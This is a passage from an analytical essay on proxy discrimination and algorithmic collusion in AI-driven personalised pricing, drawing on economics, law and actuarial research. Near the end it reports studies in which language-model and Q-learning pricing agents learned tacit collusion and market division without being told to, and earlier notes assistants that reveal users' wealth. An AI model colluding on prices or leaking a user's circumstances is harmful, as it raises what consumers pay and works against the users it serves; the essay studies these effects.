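Giving a customer M raises the quote from $6 to $10. The agent therefore engages in proxy discrimination in both worlds, provided that group influences which device customers buy and that people have decided to treat the device as a proxy. If device and group are correlated only because both depend on, say, region, M isn't a proxy under this definition, even though each customer pays the same price as before.

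People could also judge the two worlds differently. Kilbertus and colleagues discuss admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Many people accept department choice as a legitimate explanation. A seller in the device world might argue that people who choose M like expensive things. Data cannot settle whether to accept that argument. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that different causal graphs can produce identical data on group, features and outcomes. For some pairs of worlds, then, even complete records would not show whether the group affects the decision by an unacceptable route.

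Under the causal definition, an agent can proxy discriminate even when the proxy is left out of its inputs, and including the proxy can remove the discrimination. Suppose an agent adds $1 to the price for every product page a customer views, and owning M makes people view two more pages because the screen is larger. Even if the agent doesn't receive the device as an input, giving someone M raises their price by $2. If the agent does receive the device and subtracts $2 for M owners, the two effects cancel and the proxy discrimination disappears. H may still pay more on average if its members view more pages for some other reason, because the definition rules out only the influence that passes through the chosen proxy.

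### Why the device is useful

The code and the result of an intervention on the device are the same whatever drives demand. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) makes what drives demand the deciding question. For a practice that is neutral on its face to count as proxy discrimination, it must disproportionately harm a protected group and be useful at least partly because it does so.

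They imagine a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. The AI charges members more because they are more likely than other people to have these cancers in the family, so the insurer is using membership as a proxy for genetic information. Membership probably isn't a proxy for race, even though African Americans pay more, because it would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

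Overall, 68% of customers who own M would pay $10, compared with 32% of those who don't, a difference of 36 percentage points. In the group world, this difference disappears within each group. For example, 80% of H would pay $10 whether or not they own M. The device helps predict who would pay $10 only because it indicates group, so using it to set prices is proxy discrimination. In the device world, the 36-point difference remains within each group, so the higher price for H is at most disparate impact.

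Real markets will often fall in between. Suppose 74% of H members with M would pay $10, compared with 56% of those without it, and the figures for L are 44% and 26%. The sales records would again show 68% for M owners and 32% for everyone else. Within each group, however, the gap between people with and without the device is 18 points, half the overall gap of 36. Prince and Schwarcz would count this as proxy discrimination, because part of the device's usefulness comes from the group.

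The group can also be linked to demand through something the agent doesn't record. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, women make fewer car-insurance claims because they tend to drive more safely, and a model with no direct data on driving uses part-time work to identify them. With good data on driving, part-time work would be less useful to the model. If H pays more because its members are richer, giving the agent income data could likewise make the device useless as a proxy for group, but H would still pay more.

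The definition fails when proxy and group coincide. If everyone in H owned M and nobody in L did, we could not tell the two worlds apart, because there would be no H members without M to compare. Tschantz notes that ridge regression, a common statistical method, gives equal weight to two features that predict equally well, so someone would have to use outside knowledge to decide which is the proxy.

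Actuaries have a related definition that doesn't rely on harm to a group. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) compares two insurance portfolios with the same mix of protected groups, the same mix of other characteristics, and the same claims for each type of person. The portfolios differ only in how the protected attribute is associated with the other characteristics. A pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if it always charges the same prices in both. When a rule fails this test, the failure matters for an actual portfolio only if removing that association would change some customers' prices. According to *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), an earlier paper by Lindholm and Richman's team gave the first mathematical definition of direct and indirect discrimination.

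To apply this to a shop, we replace expected claims with demand. The agent's estimate for M owners weights each group by P(a | x), its share among M owners. Removing the link means weighting by P(a), the group's share among all customers. In the group world, the estimate for M owners becomes 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, so their price falls from $10 to $6. In the device world, the estimate stays at 68% and the price stays at $10. The actuarial definition therefore gives the same result as Prince and Schwarcz in both worlds.

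Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, turn the yes-or-no answer into a score. They accept any price of the form

π(x) = c + Σ_d v_d × μ(x, d)

where μ(x, d) is the expected claim of someone with characteristics x in group d. The constant c and the weights v_d must be the same for everyone, and the weights must be non-negative and sum to at most one. The score is the squared distance from the actual prices to the closest acceptable ones, divided by the variance of the actual prices. If one scores the agent's demand estimates in this way, the group world gets 1, the device world gets 0 and the halfway world gets 0.25, since half of the device's effect is left unexplained and the score squares it.

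The team's definition deliberately avoids causal assumptions because links between characteristics often arise from the kinds of customers an insurer happens to attract, and nobody knows the full causal graph. This makes it more practical than the causal definition for a shop with thousands of features, although applying it still requires data on protected groups.

### Intent in a rule that nobody wrote

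The term proxy discrimination originally meant something deliberate. Prince and Schwarcz give redlining as the standard example, in which financial firms refused to serve mostly African American areas and so used geography to exclude people by race covertly. Under an intentional definition, the seller must choose the proxy in order to reach the group. Neither world qualifies if the seller only wanted revenue, but both do if the seller supplied device data hoping that the agent would charge H more.

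A learned rule arguably involves no intent, because the seller asked only for revenue and the agent had no group to target. Prince and Schwarcz assume that an AI cannot intentionally discriminate independently of any human. They add that a firm's staff may not know which variables the model uses, or why those variables predict well. So it's possible that nobody meant to charge H more.

One reply is that programs can have intentions. Tschantz sees no philosophical bar to this and points to research on ascribing intentions to algorithms. I doubt that this reply helps much with the pricing agent. If M became common in L and rare in H, the agent in the group world would start charging more for other devices, as if it were pursuing H. But if H's willingness to pay dropped far enough, the agent would stop charging the higher price. This suggests that the agent tracks demand and that the group gap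 is a side effect.

The people around the agent are a better target, since they choose its inputs, price range and reward, and decide whether to keep it running. The legal scholars Alexander and Cole, whom Tschantz quotes, discuss a school whose policy works because of a link with race that the school doesn't know about. They take its ignorance as evidence of innocence. But once the school finds out, they see almost no moral difference between continuing the policy and having adopted it knowingly. On this view, a seller who learns that the device works only as a stand-in for group membership is responsible for the prices from then on.

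But this gives sellers a reason not to investigate. According to Tschantz, Grimmelmann and Westreich raise the same problem for employers who use hiring software. They would require an employer whose model has a disparate impact to explain why its scores correlate with job performance, not just show that they do. An employer who couldn't explain this would count as having used the protected attribute. Under the same rule, a seller would have to explain why M owners are willing to pay more.

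Prince and Schwarcz think intent often does not matter. If a law exists to stop people with certain genes from paying more for insurance, a program that charges them more defeats the law, whatever anyone intended. Alexander and Cole are less willing to condemn hidden proxies. They argue that the law forbids even accurate discrimination partly because using race openly reinforces hostile attitudes, which a hidden proxy does not do. They concede that someone will eventually notice the proxy, and customers who compare online prices make that more likely. Legal systems also differ on intent. Weerts and colleagues note that direct discrimination in EU law does not require it.

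Most of the writers Tschantz discusses think intent makes proxy discrimination worse but isn't required for it. This seems right for learned prices. Intent affects how much to blame the seller, but M owners pay $10 whether or not the seller meant to discriminate.

### Proxy discrimination without a price gap, and the reverse

A feature can correlate with group without affecting prices. The weak feature from the previous section, which 60% of H and 40% of L have, predicts group, but everyone still pays $6.

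Disparate impact concerns the result of pricing. H pays $2.40 more on average in both worlds, so if H is a protected group, the gap could count as disparate impact in either world, whatever explains it. Prince and Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a particularly harmful kind of disparate impact. Lindholm and colleagues argue that neither implies the other, showing that groups can pay different amounts without proxy discrimination and that proxy discrimination can persist when groups pay equal amounts.

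Datta and colleagues give an example of proxy use without a gap between groups. A bank offers loans to people in mostly white zip codes. To hide this, it also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably turn it down. Offers no longer correlate with race, but the bank still uses zip code as a proxy for it.

Requiring equal prices can also prevent one insurer from using a characteristic that another may use. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a characteristic that fully explains average claims at two insurers but happens to correlate with a protected attribute only among the first insurer's customers. If prices had to be independent of the attribute, only the second insurer could use the characteristic. Removing proxy discrimination can even widen a price gap between groups.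 In a health-insurance example from the 2024 paper, women are younger than men on average, and when age and sex are strongly correlated, the price free of proxy discrimination differs more between men and women than the price from simple blinding does.

It also matters which group the law protects. If it protects L, Prince and Schwarcz's requirement of disproportionate harm isn't met, because L pays less on average in the group world. But one in five L members owns M and is quoted $10 because most M owners belong to H, though only 20% of these L members would pay that price. Their quote still counts as proxy discrimination under the actuarial definition.

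### Three harder cases

Suppose a taxi app's agent finds that people whose phones are almost out of battery accept higher fares, because they urgently need to book. A low battery raises everyone's willingness to pay by the same amount, but members of L have older phones that run down sooner, so they pay more on average.

Next, suppose a shop's agent charges more in postcodes with few competing shops, as Staples did. More members of L live in these postcodes, but at any given address both groups have the same demand.

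Finally, suppose a shop in the group world holds a lottery that gives 12 customers a "preview member" label, and nine of them happen to belong to H. On average, 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of such a set would pay $10, so the agent learns to charge people with the label $10. A fair lottery picks nine or more members of H about 7% of the time. With 20 such labels, the chance that this happens at least once is 78%.

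| Definition | Low battery | Few shops | Lottery label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | yes | yes | yes, among current customers |
| Program-based | if a judge objects | if a judge objects | no |
| Causal | if people label it a proxy | if people label it a proxy | no |
| Prince and Schwarcz's | no | no | yes |
| Actuarial | no | no | yes |
| Intentional | if the seller aimed at L | if the seller aimed at L | no |

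Many people would object to charging someone more because they are in trouble, but the narrower definitions don't cover this in the battery example, because battery level is a proxy for urgency, which isn't a protected attribute. Hellman, another author Tschantz discusses, uses the term proxy discrimination more broadly for selecting one group in order to reach another, as when a law firm hires from the top tenth of a class to get effective lawyers. By her usage, a seller who deliberately charged people more when their battery was low would be discriminating by proxy against people in a hurry. That usage seems reasonable, but it doesn't make the practice a matter of race or sex any more than the law firm's hiring is.

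Whether the postcode case is proxy discrimination depends on how far back one looks. If the agent had the distance to the nearest rival, it would no longer need the postcode, which suggests that the postcode is a proxy for competition. But shops may have stayed away from an area because of who lived there, so that group membership helped to cause the lack of competition. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition and the actuarial one, this is still not proxy discrimination, because today's demand depends only on the place. I think this is their main weakness, since past discrimination stops counting once it has become a fact about a neighbourhood. Under the causal definition, the postcode can be labelled a proxy for this reason, but only if people agree to do so.

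The lottery label reverses the pattern. It is not a proxy in the causal sense, because group has no influence on who wins, or in the program-based sense, because belonging to H barely predicts whether someone won. It is a proxy under the actuarial definition, which disregards the reason for the correlation. The label raises the price only because nine of the 12 winners belong to H, which also makes it useful in the way Prince and Schwarcz describe. If the shop draws many more winners, H's share will tend towards half and the agent will go back to charging $6. Until then, the three winners from L are quoted $10 because most of the other winners belong to H.

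## What device, location and behaviour reveal, and what sellers use

To tell whether a real shop resembles the group world or the device world, we need to know how a signal relates to demand and to group membership, and whether it still predicts demand within a group. Researchers have measured some of these relationships, but rarely in the same data. Some of the best-known numbers measure the cost of serving a customer rather than what the customer would pay.

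### Browsing and purchase history

The most detailed study of browsing data, Shiller's *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (2016), examines Netflix in 2006, when the company rented out DVDs by post. Shiller used the web histories of 61,312 American computer users, covering visits to 4,788 websites, along with each household's race, income range, age range, size and region. Shiller counted people as subscribers if they averaged more than two pages per visit to Netflix's site.

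Netflix offered everyone the same prices, so the records don't show how anyone would have reacted to a different one. Shiller used a model to estimate this. He used machine learning to estimate each person's chance of subscribing from their browsing, and assumed that people with a higher chance valued the service more. To estimate how demand would respond to price, he assumed that Netflix's actual markup was the most profitable one. He then used these estimates to calculate the most profitable price for each person.

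Shiller (2020) reports that prices based on browsing would have raised profit by 12.99%, compared with 0.25% for prices based on demographics alone. The earlier working paper put the gains at 14.55% and 0.30%. In the working paper, the highest personalised price was about 63% above the uniform price, the median was 4% below it and the lowest was nearly 10% below. Visits to film sites predicted subscription, but so did visits to Amazon and Wikipedia, which few customers would think to avoid.

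The gain looks large partly because Shiller measures it against total profit, which was about $65 million on revenue of $997 million. A 14.55% increase in that profit is about 1% of revenue. The model allows people to value the service differently but assumes that a dollar matters equally to all of them, so it may understate what income reveals about demand.

The demographic variables, which included race and income, together raised profit by only a fraction of a percent, so racial and income groups can't have differed much in their estimated demand for DVD rental. If the browsing model was about right on average for each racial group, prices based on browsing probably wouldn't have differed much between those groups either. The premise that groups differ in demand seems to have been weak for this product, even though browsing data was very informative about individuals.

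Records of what a customer has paid for the same product before are more direct evidence of demand, but customers can manipulate them. Shiller cites theoretical work in which customers realise that buying at a high price will lead to high prices for them later, so they hold back from buying and the seller's gain disappears. Browsing data are harder to manipulate, because a customer would have to change thousands of habits to get a lower price on one product.

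### Location and registration forms

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, measured demand for ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. In August and September 2015, 7,867 prospective customers, mostly small firms, each saw one of ten randomly assigned prices between $19 and $399. At the usual price of $99, 24% subscribed, compared with 11% at $399. Serving another customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so extra revenue is nearly all profit.

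Before seeing a price, each firm filled in a registration form. Dubé and Misra built 133 variables from 12 of the answers, such as the state where the job was and whether it came with medical insurance. They used no cookies or other tracking. Their model estimated the best single price at $327 and the best personalised prices at $126 to $6,292.

The 19% gain in expected profit from personalised pricing depends on those extreme prices. About a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price tested. When Dubé and Misra capped prices at $499, the expected gain over the best single price fell to 8%.

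They then tested the capped prices on about 5,300 new small firms in October and November 2015.

| Price | Share who subscribed | Revenue per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|
| $99 for everyone | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 for everyone | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalised, up to $499 | 15% | $41.59 |

Personalised prices earned 10% more than the $249 price, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The evidence that ZipRecruiter had been charging too little is much stronger. A month after the first experiment, the company raised its base price to $249, which it still charged in May 2021.

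In Dubé and Misra's experiment, leaving out the US state or Canadian province changed the distribution of personalised prices more than leaving out job category, benefits or any other type of information. By contrast, Shiller found that for Netflix, two people in the same zip code were hardly more alike in their predicted chance of subscribing than two people from different zip codes. Location may matter more for recruitment, since hiring conditions vary from place to place.

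A zip code can predict race well and still be useless for pricing a particular product. An agent pricing DVD rentals would have had little reason to use it. Location did affect ZipRecruiter's prices, but its customers were firms, so the experiment doesn't show whether people of different races or sexes would have paid different amounts.

### Phones as a sign of income and of default

The evidence that purchases predict group membership comes from a large American survey, which asked people thousands of yes-or-no questions about what they bought or owned. In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) used answers given by between 15,352 and 22,033 people a year from 1992 to 2016. They trained a program to guess which of two groups a person belonged to, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

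According to Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers work, iPhone ownership in 2016 correctly distinguished people in the top quarter of households by income from those in the bottom quarter 69% of the time. No other brand was as good a predictor in any year.

In the example with groups H and L, a 69% signal would be just strong enough to change the price. If 69% of H and 31% of L owned device M, 69% of its owners would belong to H, slightly more than the two thirds needed to make $10 the better price. The agent would earn $6.14 per owner at $10 and $6.00 at the lower price. Real shops also have middle-income customers, who would weaken the signal. So the phone alone gives a seller only a rough idea of income, though it can add to other signals.

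Many purchases together can identify a protected group much more reliably. Bertrand and Kamenica could tell men from women perfectly using the survey's consumption questions, one of which is whether the respondent has used lipstick in the past six months. They also found that white and non-white Americans had become easier to tell apart by what they bought. This supports the premise that some features predict the group, but the survey had no questions about what respondents would pay for a given product.

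Some sellers have used a protected attribute directly. Dubé and Misra cite a 2004 study by List, who found that sports card dealers treated minority status as a proxy for willingness to pay. Those dealers bargained face to face and could see whom they were dealing with.

Device data also appear in research on credit. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that sends goods before collecting payment. About 1% of customers never paid, even after three reminders. The shop recorded simple facts that any website can collect, which Berg and colleagues call a digital footprint.

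| Signal | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|
| Ordered on a desktop computer | 0.74% |
| Ordered on a mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Apple's iOS | 1.07% |
| Android | 1.79% |
| Ordered between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.97% |
| Made an error in the email address | 5.09% |

Ten such variables predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau's score. Given one customer who paid and one who defaulted, a model using these variables would identify the defaulter 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% using the score and 73.6% using both.

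These figures measure default risk, which is a cost to the seller. They don't show that iPhone owners would pay more for a sofa. The shop used the footprint only to decide who could pay after delivery, and everyone saw the same prices.

Owning an iPhone can therefore raise or lower the price a person is offered. iPhone owners probably have higher incomes, which would often lead a shop's agent to charge them more, but they are also less likely to default, which would lead a lender to charge them less. An interest rate set to maximise profit combines both effects, and someone who sees only the rate can't separate them.

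Berg and colleagues also tested whether the footprint was merely a stand-in for age, gender or region, and found that it was not. The association between device type and age, for example, was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). In the German shop, the footprint therefore seems to predict default mostly through something other than customers' age or gender. The same may not be true of demand, because a signal can predict default for one reason and willingness to pay for another.

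### What a shopping assistant gives away

AI shopping assistants give sellers a signal that doesn't depend on cookies or devices. In the headphone experiment described earlier, Alavi and Nozari found that a language model could estimate a customer's spending limit almost dollar for dollar from the way the customer's assistant shopped. A graduate student's assistant asked whether better noise cancellation was worth another $40. An audiophile's assistant asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $399.99.

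The customer descriptions in the main experiment contained phrases such as "every dollar matters", which an assistant could have passed on, so Alavi and Nozari rewrote them without any words about money. One customer was a nursing student who worked part-time in a café and lived with her parents in a working-class suburb. Another was a retired recording engineer with a listening room at home. The estimate still rose by $0.85 for each extra dollar in the intended limit. An assistant can thus convey a customer's social position through the questions it asks, which gives a seller a proxy that would not appear in a list of inputs.

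The estimates were more useful for ranking customers than for setting their prices. In the main experiment, 58% of them fell within 25% of the intended limit. When Alavi and Nozari removed all dollar amounts from the conversations, the model still ranked the six customer types correctly, but it estimated the audiophile's limit at $1,390 instead of $500. A seller could work out the price level from its own sales and use the ranking to divide customers into segments.

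Telling the assistant to be discreet wouldn't help much, because it reveals the limit by doing its job well. Alavi and Nozari suggest changing the arrangement instead, for example by sending requests through an intermediary that anonymises customers. The seller in their experiment had a fixed list of prices and could discount by at most 10%, so the experiment shows what an assistant can reveal, but not that any shop charges more because of it.

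An assistant with access to a customer's email can learn even more. Priyanshu and colleagues gave assistants no profile of the user but let them read the user's inbox. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, the flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $175 more than those it recommended to poorer ones, and it nearly always chose to open emails about money. When it could read the whole inbox, the difference was $91. In this study the assistant itself did the steering, but a seller could exploit the same information if the assistant's choices revealed it.

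### Systems that companies have described

These studies show what sellers could learn, but there is less evidence of what they actually use. The best of it comes from companies that let researchers publish results. The home-decor retailer described earlier chooses each customer's discount from browsing and purchase history. In a three-week experiment, ZipRecruiter charged about 2,500 firms personalised prices using a model that did not update as sales came in.

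Alibaba's system on Tmall is the clearest commercial example of reinforcement learning in pricing. In a field experiment, it did better than the prices set by the company's specialists. But every customer saw the same price at the same time, so the system could learn that a product would sell at a higher price, but not that a particular person would pay it. Other systems had richer customer data but used less advanced learning methods.

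Delta Air Lines' use of AI pricing shows how hard it is to judge a system from public statements. *Delta Air assures US lawmakers it will not personalize fares using AI* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Delta planned to use AI pricing software from the Israeli company Fetcherr on 20% of its domestic network by the end of 2025. In July 2025 three Democratic senators wrote to Delta. *Warner & Colleagues Demand Answers from Delta on Use of AI* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025) described the plan as surveillance-based pricing that would probably raise fares to each customer's "pain point". According to *Senators raise alarm over Delta's AI pricing plan* (Axios, 2025), the senators also complained that customers couldn't know what data the companies would collect or how they would train the algorithm.

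Delta (2025) replied that the senators were wrong to assume it used or intended to use personal data to set individual prices, and said it was testing AI to inform its dynamic pricing. *Delta Air Lines Responds to Concerns Over AI Pricing Practices* (Wessler, 2025) quotes the airline as having "zero tolerance for discriminatory or predatory pricing". In a letter published that November by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), some members of the House of Representatives said that Delta had failed to answer any of the senators' substantive questions.

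The senators inferred what the software would do from Delta's plans, and Delta described its own system, but neither measured fares. Delta's denial is specific, and it would be unreasonable to treat it as an admission, but it covers only prices set for individuals using their personal data. Without contradicting that denial, an agent that knew only routes, dates and sales could still learn to charge more on routes whose passengers have few alternatives, much as Staples charged more where it had no nearby rival.

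Even a price that everyone can see may be tailored to one person. Shiller (2022), in *Discreet Personalized Pricing*, describes a seller that sets its public price to suit the customer who is about to arrive and then keeps it there for a while, which looks like dynamic pricing to observers. Shiller thinks pricing algorithms could arrive at this strategy without anyone intending it. There is no sign that Delta does this, but the example shows why a company's label for its pricing can't establish how it sets its prices.

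### What the FTC staff found in January 2025

The FTC ordered several companies that sell pricing tools to retailers to hand over information, and its staff published their first observations in January 2025. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the tools ranged from setting prices for groups of stores to choosing which promotions to show an individual. They could draw on a shopper's precise location, browsing history, mouse movements and the items left in an online basket. The companies' clients included grocers, clothing shops, hardware stores, travel companies and financial firms.

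Some of the data come very close to protected attributes. Certain tools could record or infer a shopper's skin tone or eligibility for food assistance. A seller who gave an agent data on skin tone would not be blinding it to race. The staff also mentioned using aggregated sales of goods such as eggs or halal meat to set prices across a group of stores. Sales of halal meat could be a proxy for religion, even if the seller had no data on any individual.

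The staff's findings are better evidence than advertising because they rest on information that the companies gave to a regulator. But they mostly concern what the tools can do, and a tool's ability to use skin tone doesn't show that a retailer has set a price with it. The summaries were heavily redacted, and the staff said that they were not assessing whether anyone had broken the law. Several companies reported that their tools raised revenue and lowered costs, but they would tell potential customers the same thing.

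Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted against publishing the findings so early, arguing that a report based on initial observations could undermine trust in the FTC's studies of this kind. The evidence was indeed preliminary, since the staff had not yet measured how the tools affected the prices people paid. Ferguson was not defending personalised pricing, which he had earlier said consumers might well see as unfair or even manipulative. After becoming chair, he closed the FTC's request for public comments on surveillance pricing more than two months early.

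### The comparison that is missing

To find out whether the signals that raise prices correlate with membership in protected groups, a researcher needs data on signals, demand and group membership for the same people.

| Study | Data on demand | Data on group |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Subscriptions at fixed prices, plus a model | Race, income, age |
| Dubé and Misra | Purchases at random prices | None, as the customers were firms |
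| Berg and colleagues | None, only default | Age, gender |
| Bertrand and Kamenica | None, only what people own or use | Race, sex, income, education |
| Alavi and Nozari | Limits chosen by the researchers | Invented customers |

Shiller's data come closest, but they cover one product in 2006 and contain no variation in price. Even the direction of a price gap between groups is hard to predict from the other evidence. If a protected group has lower incomes on average, an agent that charges iPhone owners more may charge that group less. But the group may pay more where it has fewer shops to choose from, or where its members need a loan badly enough to accept a poor offer.

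A large seller could run the missing experiment by varying prices at random, as ZipRecruiter did, and asking customers to state their race or sex in a survey kept separate from pricing. Suppose 15% of one group and 18% of another would buy at a given price. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the seller would need about 2,400 customers from each group. Testing ten prices would take 48,000 customers, roughly six times as many as in ZipRecruiter's first experiment. Checking whether a device still predicts demand within each group would take about twice as many, if half of each group owned it and the differences were of similar size. Few sellers could use their existing sales records, because a seller that leaves race out of its data to avoid discrimination lacks the information needed for these checks.

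## Price differences among competing learning agents

In the device example, a shop with no costs charges M owners $10 and everyone else $6. If a second shop offers M owners the same product for $9.90, it wins all of them. The first shop then does better to charge $9.80 than to sell them nothing, and the two keep undercutting each other until the price reaches cost. The same undercutting brings the $6 price down to cost, so everyone pays the same price regardless of how much they are willing to pay.

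Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024) give a general version of this result in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*. If competing firms sell identical products that cost nothing to produce, none of them makes a profit in equilibrium, where no firm could gain by changing its own prices alone. This holds however finely each firm segments its customers, and even if one firm has much better data than the others. It doesn't hold when the products differ, because a firm can charge customers who prefer its version more than cost without losing them all. Competition then limits the price gap between segments but doesn't necessarily close it.

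The argument also assumes that each firm knows when undercutting is profitable. A learning agent has only estimates from the prices it has tried, formed while the rival's agent was also changing its prices. A price may have done badly last month only because of what the rival charged then, and an agent that no longer explores won't retry that price and correct its estimate.

### Two agents that learned not to undercut

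Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran what became the standard experiment on competing pricing agents. Two Q-learning agents each sell one product and set prices simultaneously in each round. Each agent chooses among 15 prices based on both agents' prices from the previous round. These prices have 225 possible combinations, so each agent keeps 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. Each agent charges all customers the same price, so the experiment tests price levels and involves no price discrimination.

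The share of customers who buy from the first agent is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 is the quality of each product, and the final 1 accounts for customers who buy nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the products are, and a smaller number would make customers quicker to switch over a small price gap. Each unit costs the seller 1. In equilibrium both sellers would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per round. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each.

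Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the equilibrium profit and π_M the profit under a single owner. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means monopoly. Over 1,000 sessions in the main setting, the average gain was 0.85, or a profit of about 0.320 per round. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when the researchers varied how fast the agents learned and how long they explored. With three sellers it fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

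The researchers forced one agent to cut its price to see why neither undercut the other. When both agents have settled at 1.78, one that drops to about 1.60 for a single round raises its profit in that round by about a tenth. The rival then cuts its own price to about 1.54 in the next round, and prices usually take five to seven rounds to recover. Overall, the agent that cut its price first loses an average of 3% to 4% of its discounted profit, which gives less weight to later rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

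Agents that gave little weight to future profits ended up close to the competitive price, with a gain of 0.16. One would expect this if the prospect of a price war kept the other agents' prices up. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to collude, although nobody told them to and they could communicate only through their prices.

### Petrol stations and language models

Field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Because a station might adopt the software in response to changes in its market, they used the adoption decisions of the stations' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

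Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the pricing software. An earlier version of the study by Assad and colleagues found a 28% increase in markets with two adopting stations and no change where only one had adopted. If margins had risen only because the software was better at finding the right price, stations without rivals should have gained too. The study can't show how the software learned, or whether it learned at all, because the researchers inferred which stations used it from their prices.

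Everyone at a given station sees the same price, so the software did not discriminate between drivers there. But drivers in a town where every station adopted the software would have paid more than drivers in a similar town where one station did not. If different groups live in the two towns, they pay different prices for petrol, much as Staples customers paid different prices depending on where rival shops were.

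Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues built. They instructed each model in everyday language to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that the competitor was a computer. The models received only the prices in each round and their own sales, not the demand formula. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without the long training that Q-learning needs.

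Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could bring in more sales. Both led to supra-competitive prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level and led the models to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset a session to an earlier point, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage from another session that advised against a price war, and let the session continue. Prices were then substantially higher. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

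These models set one price for all customers. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, language models quoted each customer a separate price, but their rivals followed fixed rules. Neither experiment shows what happens when two learning agents compete for customers they can tell apart.

### Dividing customers by segment

In a paper revised in August 2026, Xu and colleagues simulate two Q-learning agents selling an identical product that costs nothing to supply. One buyer arrives per round. Each agent receives a label that places the buyer in a segment, then quotes one of 200 prices. The buyer takes the lower quote if it doesn't exceed her willingness to pay, and chooses at random if the quotes are equal. The agents keep separate estimates for each segment but no record of past prices, so neither can punish the other for undercutting in the previous round.

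The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times, continuing each run until prices stopped changing, which took about five million buyers on average. Their collusion index, like the profit gain, is 0 at the competitive profit, which is zero here, and 1 at the monopoly profit.

When there was only one segment, the agents always settled on the same price, usually a high one, and split the customers. With more segments, they mostly divided the segments between them. One agent or the other was cheaper in 93% of segments when there were two segments, and in 86% when there were 16. An agent charged a high price in some of the segments it had won and little more than cost in others.

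Human cartels also divide markets, with each member staying out of the others' territory because they would invade its own in return. Xu and colleagues' agents can't make such a threat. The researchers instead attribute the pattern to the part of the Q-learning update that counts the value of the next state. The next state is the next buyer's segment, so high profits in one segment raise the estimates in all the others.

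Suppose there are two equally common segments and the agents use a discount factor of 0.95 per round. Agent A sells to segment 1 at $8. In segment 2, agent B charges $8 and A charges more, so A sells nothing there. A earns $4 per round on average, so its discounted future profit is 0.95 × 4 ÷ 0.05 = $76. A's value estimate for its segment 1 price settles near 8 + 76 = $84. Its estimate for its segment 2 price settles near $76, although that price earns nothing.

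A could win segment 2 by asking $7.90. But suppose it last tried that price during a price war, when it was earning about $1 per round and its future profits were worth only $19. The estimate for $7.90 was then at most 19 + 7.90, or about 27, and it has not changed since, because A updates estimates only for the prices it charges. Since 76 is more than 27, A leaves segment 2 to B. It has nearly stopped exploring, so it is unlikely to try $7.90 again and correct the estimate.

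A similar error ends the price wars. While the agents undercut each other, they overestimate the value of low prices, because their estimates include future profits from a time when prices were higher. Low prices bring in little, so these estimates fall until some higher price looks better and both agents raise their prices sharply. Early in training, the undercutting soon resumes, but once exploration has nearly stopped, the increase can last. In a single segment, it lasts only if both agents choose the same price. With several segments, it can also last if each agent is the cheaper seller in some of them.

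### Which customers pay the high prices

In most of the simulations, willingness to pay varied evenly between 5 and 20, and the segments grouped buyers with similar values. When both agents used the same four or more segments, the collusion index was generally higher in the segments with higher willingness to pay. Buyers in those segments paid more because their monopoly price was higher and the agents' prices came closer to it. Xu and colleagues argue that the index was higher there because a high-value segment produces more profit to spill over, so it does more to keep the whole division stable.

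With two segments the pattern reversed. Each agent usually took one segment and the two earned similar profits, so the high-value segment yielded a smaller share of its potential profit. The device example has only two segments, M owners and everyone else, so the simulations don't imply that collusion would be greater among M owners. With more detailed data, a group that is common in high-value segments could keep paying more even with two identical sellers competing for its members.

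Finer segmentation reduced collusion overall.

| Setting | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| One segment for all buyers | 0.737 |
| 16 segments, with a separate agent for each | 0.612 |
| 16 segments, with one agent per firm for all of them | 0.261 |

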